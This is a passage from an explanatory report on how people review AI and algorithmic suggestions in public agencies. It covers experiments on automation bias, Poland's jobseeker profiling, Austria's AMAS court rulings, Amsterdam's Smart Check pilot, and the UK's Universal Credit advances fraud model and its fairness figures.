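An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise accuracy from 56 per cent, roughly the unaided level here, to about 70 per cent. Only the display with a recommendation did clearly better than no support, but the two displays did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that withholding the recommendation improves decisions, and it does not settle whether withholding it makes them worse.

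The recommendation may not account for all of the improvement, either. In about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. The answers clinicians settled on before that point were right 64 per cent of the time in these cases, compared with 55 or 56 per cent in the others.

### Making errors easy to find

Checking a model's suggestion is worthwhile for a busy person only if it takes less effort than redoing the task. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking was the easier of the two.

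Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of help with checking. They asked 162 people to judge answers that a language model had extracted from science articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw another model's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

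Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the number of answers they accepted did. With 30 per cent of answers wrong, the two published averages are

accuracy = 0.7 × right answers accepted + 0.3 × wrong answers rejected

acceptance = 0.7 × right answers accepted + 0.3 × wrong answers accepted

and solving them gives approximate figures for the last two columns:

| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Acceptance | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
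|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

People given the explanation worked fastest and let through more than half of the errors. The researchers had instructed the second model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. The kind of help made no difference to accuracy on short answers, such as where a study took place, but the explanations reduced accuracy on answers that drew on several parts of the article.

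To help people check a wage or a date, an agency should show the relevant lines of the document and leave out the model's argument. Those lines need to be visible without a click. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. In the paper's own fact-checking experiment, 208 people could open the evidence inside the task. They rated it the most useful information they had, but used it less when they also saw an explanation.

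Easier checking can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Many review procedures ask people for reasons only when they depart from the model. This is a problem because people reject fewer suggestions when only rejection takes extra work, as Beck and colleagues found. Asking for a reason whether people accept or reject a suggestion removes that imbalance.

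*Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested written justification by giving students eight suggestions for revising their writing, some sound and some flawed. Students who had to write justifications had 73 per cent lower odds of accepting a flawed suggestion than students who only made selections. A student who would otherwise accept 60 per cent of flawed suggestions would then accept about 29 per cent. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall significantly. This is the most encouraging result among the remedies because students became more selective rather than just more suspicious.

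An official who writes hundreds of justifications a month could start pasting in a stock phrase like "consistent with the documents". Asking for a specific fact, such as the line of the payslip that shows the wages, would make that harder.

### Planting known errors

Bengio and colleagues also mention a proposal for "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on a system, but they give no figures for whether such drills improve reviewing. The mammogram experiment shows what a drill can reveal. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the readers' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

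A benefits agency could test its reviewers by adding files with altered wage figures to their queue and stopping each test file before it affects a payment. It would also need files in which the model is right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score. Some test files should contain a problem that the model has not flagged, since none of the remedies above directly addresses omission errors.

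Results for one person would be very imprecise. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. The agency could compare teams or screen designs this way long before it had enough data to judge an individual fairly.

### When reviewers ignore good advice

Reducing a model's influence is a poor goal if its advice is usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect and following only the correct advice.

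The injury experiment contains clear examples of under-reliance. When clinicians who had already chosen a wrong answer saw a correct recommendation, they kept their answer 51 times and switched to the right one only 15 times. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Models have improved greatly since then, so ignoring them could now lead to more errors.

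The problem extends beyond doctors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from earlier research that laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse.

Whether checking helps depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose officials review 1,000 facts, of which the model got 980 right, and they behave like the people who had the full article. They would catch about 15 of the 20 errors but reject about 90 correct facts. That makes 95 wrong verdicts, compared with 20 if they had accepted everything. Checking reduces the total only if

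error rate × errors caught > (1 − error rate) × right facts rejected

where the last term on each side is a share. For these reviewers, that requires a model that is wrong more than about 11 per cent of the time. People would probably reject fewer facts if they knew errors were rare. The cost of a wrong rejection matters too. If it only prompts a second look at the payslip, 90 of them cost a few hours, and the 15 errors caught may well be worth it. If the official replaces a right figure with a wrong one, the review harms more claimants than it helps.

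### Officials with caseloads

Laboratory results are a better guide to the direction of these effects in real offices than to their size. There is good reason to expect that a wrong figure will shift an official's judgement towards it, and that she will correct less when correcting takes more work. The size of these effects in a benefits office is harder to predict, partly because the experiments included far more errors than a working system should produce. In the injury, article and emissions experiments, between a quarter and more than half of the suggestions were wrong. An official who meets one error in fifty files may stop looking for errors.

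Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists feel time pressure from the volume of cases, not from a countdown on each image, and the same is true of officials with a backlog. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment checked ten tables, which is too few to show the effect of fatigue. Officials may use a system for years and rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong.

Officials can also be blamed for a decision. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a person who suffers an extra loss when she takes a risk against a system's advice and it turns out badly. As a result, she follows the recommendation more than she should and relies less on her own knowledge of the case. Online workers face no such loss, so experiments on them may understate how much officials defer. Several clinicians in the injury study worried about the legal consequences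 of ignoring a recommendation. But experienced staff may defer less than novices, and the field trials with judges found only modest shifts towards the recommendation.

An agency therefore has to measure its own officials, but it can do this without slowing down every claim. It could pick 3,000 of its 100,000 yearly rent claims at random and have officials decide those before seeing the model's suggestion. At five extra minutes each, this would take 250 hours a year. If an official changed her mind after seeing the suggestion, a second official could settle the claim without knowing which answer came from the model. The agency would then learn whether the changes were mostly improvements.

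## Jobseeker profiles that caseworkers may change

From 2014 to 2019, busy officials in job centres across Poland were in much the same position as the participants in those experiments. A program scored every unemployed person and recommended one of three "profiles of assistance", which determined what help the person could apply for. The official who interviewed the person, called a client counsellor, could change the profile but almost always accepted it. Austria's employment service developed a similar tool, and a regulator and two courts disagreed for five years over whether having the final say meant that the service's advisers, rather than the tool, made the decision.

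### Twenty-four questions, three profiles

The Polish program used answers to 24 questions. Eight came from data the job centre already had, such as age, sex, education and time out of work. The counsellor filled in the other sixteen during the interview by ticking options on a list. Each answer carried 0 to 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". The program added the points into two scores, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for "readiness to enter or return" to it. It then multiplied them by coefficients and compared the result with fixed limits.

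Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* gives the limits as 22 and 59 points out of a possible 155. The shares in the table come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*.

| Profile | Points | Help available | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 22 | Mainly job placement; training or a start-up subsidy in justified cases | 2% |
| II | Over 22, up to 59 | The full range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs | 65% |
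| III | Over 59 | No regular programmes, only optional or outsourced ones that few job centres ran | 33% |

Profile III therefore left 300,000 to 400,000 people a year with almost no help. Its one advantage was that they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. The scheme had no procedure for appealing a profile.

Many of the points depended on attitudes. A jobseeker who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points, and another 4 if she would not have registered had she been insured elsewhere. She received 7 more if she said the agency should find her a job. Every woman also received 1 point. A woman who met all these conditions received 16 points, most of what it took to move from profile I to profile II.

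### Officials set the points

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, used internal documents and interviews with twelve participants to trace how the labour ministry built the scoring. Civil servants from the ministry and eight job centres wrote the questions and agreed the points in discussion. A statistician joined later to make the questionnaire more reliable and to adjust the formula until it divided people from a pilot in the ministry's target proportions of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, and estimated in its own documents that this would affect hundreds of thousands of people. It told neither parliament nor the public about the targets. Judging by Niklas's figures, the formula also badly missed the target for profile I.

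The Polish program was a set of rules written by officials, with limits tuned to a quota. It was not a learned model, because nobody fitted the points to data on who later found work. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) similarly concludes that the designers fitted the formula to prior assumptions and not to the results of any analysis.

The rules did not come from the law either. The team had a first version in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the act that introduced profiling. In that act, parliament specified only that help should suit a person's needs. Willingness to work without a contract counted as a good sign in the questionnaire, although Polish law requires a written contract.

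The case is still useful for understanding learned models, because a counsellor would have had to take the same steps to reject a profile produced by a regression. A learned score might have been more accurate, which would have made accepting it less harmful, but it might also have been harder to question. The pressures on the counsellor therefore generalize to other systems better than the exact override rate does.

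### What it took to change a profile

The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. Counsellors had to type a justification for changing a profile, but not for accepting one. The software warned them that it registered all changes, and the ministry could look these changes up.

Counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, according to early ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the early rate at just under 1 per cent, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that corrections stayed below 4 per cent. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. These figures are compatible because there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, so a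 counsellor who changed 0.58 per cent of their profiles would have changed one or two.

Lack of time was one reason for the low rate. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69 per cent took four minutes or less. At one understaffed office, an interview took about seven minutes and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day. If one counsellor saw 65 people in a day, the interviews alone would take more than seven and a half hours. If a justification took three minutes to write, disagreeing with one profile in ten would add about 20 minutes.

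According to AlgorithmWatch, counsellors also worried about how supervisors would react if someone later questioned a decision. Changing a profile left a record and a typed reason that a supervisor could criticise, whereas an accepted profile looked like the program's own result.

A small calculation shows how such costs reduce overrides. Let p be the probability, in the counsellor's view, that her profile is right and the program's is wrong, and assume that otherwise the program is right. If getting the profile right is worth b to her, and changing it costs her c in time and risk, a change is worthwhile only if

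(2p − 1) × b > c

When changing a profile takes no effort, a counsellor does it whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure. When the effort is equivalent to 0.6 of b, she has to be more than 80 per cent sure. The override rate then falls even though she trusts the program no more than before. This needs a different remedy from automation bias, because training counsellors to be sceptical will achieve little if they are already sceptical and don't have three minutes to spare.

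### Reading a low override rate

The override rate of 0.58 per cent understates how often counsellors effectively made the decision themselves, because some steered the program through the answers they entered. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, and none of them was homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, some counsellors ticked the nearest option, such as "too much competition" or poor job-search skills, or made sure that the person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score. When a counsellor chose answers to get the profile she wanted, the software recorded no override.

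Counsellors may also have agreed with many profiles anyway. In a hypothetical example, two regions each hold 1,000 interviews and report an override rate of 0.6 per cent. In the first, counsellors working without the program would have chosen a different profile for 20 people. They get the result they want for 14 of them by adjusting the answers and for 6 by overriding, so the program changes nothing. In the second, they would have chosen differently for 200 people, but they adjust the answers for 50 and override 6, so the program determines the other 144 outcomes.

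Other evidence suggests that the program did influence decisions. The ministry claimed in 2015 that its prompts had greatly reduced the variation between employees' decisions. Many staff disliked the tool, and in an official evaluation 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless for their daily work. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that frontline staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. General approval of the tool therefore can't explain the low rate. The program's influence varied from office to office. Niklas describes clerks who let the computer decide, others who treated its result as one part of a wider assessment, and others who adjusted the profile to what the person wanted.

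Only a comparison like the one in the bail trials could show how many people got a different profile because of the program.

### How the Polish scheme ended

The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the ministry to obtain the scoring rules and won in 2016. Publishing the rules helped people understand their profiles, but also helped some of them game the interview. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

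The national human rights commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court on a more formal point. In 2018 the court ruled that parliament should have specified in the act which personal data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The government then abolished profiling by December 2019. Listing the data in the act would have met the court's objection, but it would not have affected the five-minute interviews or the warning about changes.

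### Austria's regression model

Austria's Public Employment Service began developing its Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) in 2016. AMAS was a learned model that used regression on data about jobseekers to estimate the probability that a person would be in work for a set number of days within a set future period. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), lists the model's inputs as age group, sex, country group, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the current case.

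The model sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work. The service intended to give the most support to the middle group and to concentrate on quick placement for the high group. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could still use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not expensive specialist training.

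Polish officials had decided to give women one point for their sex. A regression instead takes its weights for sex and age from past outcomes. If women found work less often than men with otherwise identical records, the model will give women lower estimates, whether or not employer discrimination was the reason. A lower estimate could move a woman from the high group to the medium one, where she gets more support, or from the medium group to the low one, where she loses access to the specialist training. Either result could be unfair even if the prediction is accurate.

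The model left out motivation, addiction, debt and housing, and recorded education at only three levels. Advisers therefore had good reasons to depart from its estimate. They had to discuss the estimate with the jobseeker, record any disagreement, and make the final decision on the jobseeker's group themselves.

### Four rulings on the adviser's final say

EU data protection law generally forbids decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, unless an exception applies, such as a specific law that permits them. Whether this ban covered AMAS depended on the advisers.

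| Date | Body | Ruling | View of the adviser's final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | Banned AMAS from January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis | Internal guidelines could not rule out decisions based only on the score |
| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban | Sufficient, given the guidelines and training |
| December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Overturned that judgment | Insufficient if the score was decisive in practice |
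| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban again | Substantive, because advisers could and sometimes had to depart from the score |

In 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied a new European ruling on credit scores. It accepted that guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely on AMAS alone, but held that the score could still be decisive in assigning jobseekers to groups. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it. This is close to a test of the model's influence, since advisers' formal power to disagree with the score is not enough to determine the result.

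The 2025 judgment rested mostly on evidence about how the service had organised the work. PPC Land reports that advisers received an explanation of each classification and could ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible. The software could not overwrite a value that an adviser had corrected. The service also monitored corrections so it could intervene if advisers routinely accepted the model's result. The court found no indication that advisers would nevertheless treat the score as decisive.

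The Polish experience gives some reason for doubt, because Polish counsellors also had written permission to change a profile and hardly ever used it. But monitoring in Poland drew attention to counsellors who changed a profile, while in Austria it would have drawn attention to advisers who never did. Staff could therefore have had opposite incentives even if the two systems kept almost identical logs.

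The service never introduced AMAS nationwide, so it is unknown whether the Austrian arrangement would have worked under a full caseload. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still file an extraordinary appeal. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, however, the service had deleted everything connected with the tool in autumn 2020, before the ruling, losing work worth about 2.5 million euros, and its head said it would not revive the project.

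### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for the failure of an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over.

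Polish counsellors were formally in a similar position. They made the final decision on every profile, but the ministry had written the questions, set the points and chosen how many people should fall into each group. Counsellors could change an individual's profile but not the formula. They also could not openly explain the result, because the ministry advised them to hide the questionnaire and its answer options from jobseekers.

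The comparison is imperfect because a plane crash leads to an investigation, whereas a wrong profile usually meant only that someone never got a training course. There was no appeal procedure, so nobody was likely to ask the counsellor about a profile she had accepted. She risked blame mainly when she departed from the program's result, and fear of blame could influence her even if no supervisor ever punished anyone. She was therefore formally responsible for the result but had a personal reason not to change it.

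### Green's critique and the case for discretion

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that such problems are typical of rules that rely on a person to supervise an algorithm. He objects first that people are unable to do what these policies expect of them. He then argues that requiring supervision that doesn't work makes a faulty tool look safe and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the tool does.

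Green proposes that institutions should have the main responsibility for oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this proposal, Poland would have had to test whether counsellors could recognise a wrong profile in a five-minute interview. Public review might also have revealed the 20–60–20 target before it affected anyone.

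The main reply is that officials need discretion because no list of questions covers everyone. A counsellor can learn that a man has no address, or that a woman would commute for three hours a day only if the pay were good enough. Without the counsellor, the program would apply the same 22 answers to everybody. On this view, the Polish ministry did not give discretion a fair trial, because it allowed staff very little time and made disagreement risky. Wagner et al. (2025) ask what options, data and time the human in the loop receives, and what liability comes with the role. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) finds that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all affected how well Polish caseworkers could oversee the algorithm; an agency can change many of these conditions.

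That reply weakens Green's claim that people can't supervise algorithms, but not his demand for evidence. An agency that promises longer interviews and no penalty for disagreeing can test both measures in a few offices before relying on them.

Discretion also disadvantaged the people who most needed help. Some counsellors used it to make sure that homeless people ended up in profile III. Job centres that placed more people in work received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. One manager described telling employees to offer training to motivated clients from profile I because they were likely to find jobs, a practice the manager called "picking raisins". The rules allowed such training for profile I clients in exceptional cases, and it left less money for everyone else.

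## Models that choose which benefit claims are investigated

A Polish counsellor who disagreed with a jobseeker's profile had met the jobseeker, but in benefit fraud control, a model often chooses which claims to investigate before any official has seen them. The model doesn't refuse claims, and investigators may judge every file fairly, but claimants whose files are never opened face no questions, delays or penalties, whatever the files contain.

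### Equal error rates, unequal penalties

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 claimants and an error rate of 5 per cent. An agency checks 10 per cent of group A and 2 per cent of group B, picking files at random within each group. Its investigators judge every file correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 500 | 500 |
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors found and penalised | 50 | 10 |
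| People checked and cleared | 950 | 190 |
| Errors that nobody finds | 450 | 490 |

Group A receives five times as many penalties as group B, although its claims are no more likely to contain errors and each decision is correct. Appeals can't correct this, because all 50 people did make an error. An audit of the investigators would not reveal the disparity, since they found errors in 5 per cent of the files from both groups. To detect it, someone has to compare how often the agency checks each group and find out how many errors are in the files it never opened.

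### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent several years trying to build a fair model for selecting which social assistance applications to investigate. Caseworkers there screen applications and send doubtful ones to an investigator, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit her home. The city wanted a learned model called Smart Check to take over the screening.

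Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and documents, and Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own data because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted Smart Check to send fewer people to investigators, with a higher share of those investigations ending in rejection. It also wanted Smart Check to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers.

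The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from its inputs in a way that people can inspect. It used 15 facts about an applicant's behaviour and circumstances. These didn't include sex or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some could be correlated with them. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. Scoring applicants this way is profiling, which matters under the EU's AI Act.

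The city consulted its participation council, a body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. According to the project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the council advised in March 2022 that the city should stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of fraud, and considered processing so much personal data disproportionate when the aim was to find a small percentage of irregularities. The developers removed variables that might lead to discrimination and continued.

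### Choosing what to equalise

The developers fitted the model to past investigations and then tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
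| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but a flag was more likely to be right if the applicant was not Dutch. The city chose to equalise the third measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice has a cost, since

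wrongly flagged share = flagged share × share of flags that are wrong

If the left side is the same for two groups but the model flags one group more often, its flags must be wrong more often for the other group.

The model at first wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. To reduce this gap, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the rest, they did the opposite. This made the two rates nearly equal, but the gap in the share of wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and everyone else.

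Such conflicts are unavoidable when groups differ in how often they need investigating. About 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation (the third row of the table divided by the fourth). Part of that difference may come from the labelling. The city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation, and caseworkers may have applied the label more readily to non-Dutch applicants.

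### The live pilot and the decision to stop

Smart Check then screened all incoming applications for several months, until August 2023. The Municipality of Amsterdam wrote in its public register that the model would label each application and an enforcement employee would then check it.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but they were about as likely to find something as when caseworkers selected the cases. One likely cause of the rise was the threshold of 0.56. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits, so the scores were too high for ordinary applicants. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of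 flags, but Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

According to the city's more favourable project page, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives decreased and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is difficult to settle because the model completely replaced the caseworkers in the pilot, so any comparison had to use their results from another period, when the applications may have been different. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to a caseworker, as in the bail trials, would have avoided this problem.

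In November 2023 the responsible alderman stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had followed the project for the city, had also advised stopping it. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. The council agreed in April 2024.

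The caseworkers could not have met a standard of certainty either. They had wrongly selected women for investigation more often than men, and stopping the model did not correct that. De Zwart's second argument is stronger, because a model that finds no more errors per investigation than caseworkers do has little benefit to set against its risks.

### Advances on Universal Credit

The United Kingdom has used a selection model on a much larger scale. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those of working age, can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first payment. Officials used to meet every claimant before paying an advance. Applications then moved online, and in 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's spending watchdog, put suspected fraud at 100,000 claims in 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. The benefits department responded with several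 controls, including a learned model that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent.

The model first determines which requests need a person's decision. Those with a high score go to an official, who approves or declines them. If the score is low and no other control intervenes, the Department for Work and Pensions pays without a person looking at the request. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), calls it the "ultimate safeguard" that there is always a human intervention and decision. This is true of the requests that the model refers, but the same document compares their payment times with those of requests that are "approved automatically".

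The officials don't see the score, and nobody tells them which requests the model selected. Their queue also includes a random sample of other requests. This does more than Amsterdam's pilot did to keep officials from deferring to a flag they can see, because the model selected every file in that pilot.

### What the fairness analysis measured

The department analysed requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compared how likely the model was to refer people in different groups, and how likely an official was to then decline the request. The department counts a declined request as a correct referral. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

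| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, although officials found fraud much less often in the older group's requests. For people aged 66 and over, the referral figure was 49, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

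Much as in the two-group example, referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, but non-UK nationals were far more likely to be referred. They were therefore also at least 2.27 times as likely to be checked and cleared. The figures can't show whether fraud is more common among non-UK nationals, because they don't cover the requests that the model didn't refer.

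The department considers the result for couples good because both figures are below 1. That assessment is too generous because the model referred couples almost as often as single people but was right only about a quarter as often. If more than about 21 per cent of referrals of single claimants were correct, couples were more likely than single claimants to face a needless check. The department did not publish that percentage.

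Age was the only legally protected characteristic the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could test, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions on matters such as race and religion. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's objection that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

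### Savings and oversight by late 2026

The model has saved little money. Trendall cites a letter in which the department's most senior official put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials declined. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* gives a similar figure of £4.4 million since May 2022. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments of Universal Credit at £6.7 billion in 2025–26 alone. The rate of overpayment fell that year from 9.7 to 8.5 per cent, but mostly because fewer people under-declared their earnings. The department says its controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud in advances than the model has directly. It has not disclosed what the model cost.

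Outsiders still know little about how the model works. The department published a transparency record in December 2025, but Trendall counted 17 fields in which it had withheld details, saying they could help fraudsters. In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry after confidential briefings. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepts the department's assurance that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. But referrals can still be unequal when nationality is left out, because other inputs can be correlated with it. The published ratio of 2.27 arose without nationality as an input.

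In an October written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister said the department does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with its use of the advances model only if a check before payment does not count as a fraud investigation, and that distinction may not matter to a claimant waiting for the money.

The department is testing a second model, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the same assurance that staff will always make the decisions.

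### When findings become training data

Selection can also distort the next version of a model. Suppose the agency in the two-group example fits a new model to its 60 findings and treats every unchecked claim as correct. It has recorded errors in 0.5 per cent of group A's claims and 0.1 per cent of group B's, so the new model will rate group A as five times riskier. If the agency divides next year's 1,200 checks in proportion to these rates, it will again check 1,000 people in group A and 200 in group B. The false difference will persist, and each year's findings will seem to confirm it. If the agency instead checks only the group with the higher recorded rate, it will record no errors in group B.

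The agency can avoid this mistake by fitting the model only to claims that investigators opened, because the error rate among those is 5 per cent in both groups. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, but the investigated files were far more suspicious than ordinary ones, and the labels contained whatever bias the investigators had.

A fairness test can also fail to detect biased labels. The UK Department for Work and Pensions derives the training labels for its advances model from the outcomes of past requests, according to its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department's fairness analysis counts a referral as correct when an official declines the request. If officials were too quick to decline young claimants, for example, a retrained model would refer more of them, and the analysis would count those referrals as correct.

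### Being checked and cleared

Most people a selection system picks out may have done nothing wrong. In the UK's existing programme of Universal Credit reviews, 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, according to research cited by IBTimes UK. People whose reviews find no error still have to produce documents and wait for the result, and they have no refusal to appeal against.

The department reports that when the model referred a request for an advance and an official approved it, the median wait was one day, compared with same-day payment when no control intervened. The delay is modest, but even a day matters to someone who has no money for food or rent. The median also doesn't show how long the longest waits were. It could still be one day if 45 per cent of these people had waited two weeks.

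The harm is greater when an agency stops a payment before investigating. In a British campaign against child benefit fraud, the tax authority stopped payments to 23,794 parents, 17,048 of whom turned out to be entitled to them. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń* cites these figures from The Guardian. The figures don't show that a learned model chose the families, but the effect on a family is the same however it was chosen.

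An agency can also end up checking the same people repeatedly, since someone whose circumstances produce a high score this year will probably have one next year. Lighthouse Reports (2023) traced people whom a similar model in Rotterdam had flagged, including a mother of two who had faced repeated investigations. An agency could limit repeat checks by exempting people for a period after it clears them.

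### The case for targeting

Checking at random would spread the burden evenly, but it would also create more of it. The UK department reports that its model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample. If 5 per cent of requests were fraudulent, random checks would find one in every 20 files, and the model one in about 7. To find 100 fraudulent requests, officials would have to check

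100 / 0.05 = 2,000 people at random, or

100 / 0.145 ≈ 690 people chosen by the model.

Random selection would therefore put 1,900 honest people through a check, compared with 590 for the model. Meeting every claimant in person, as the department once did, would burden far more. This is a good argument for targeting, even for someone who cares only about honest claimants and not about public money.

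Using a model to choose which claims to investigate helps only if the model does better than chance. Amsterdam's pilot had little advantage even over caseworkers. When MPs questioned the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in 2023 about its reviews of Universal Credit claims, one asked why it was spending so much if targeting found the same 30 per cent of incorrect claims as random sampling, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP's fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*. An official replied that AI could achieve a higher hit rate. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by 2024–25 the reviews were finding errors in 20 per cent of claims, below the 24 per cent the department had expected.

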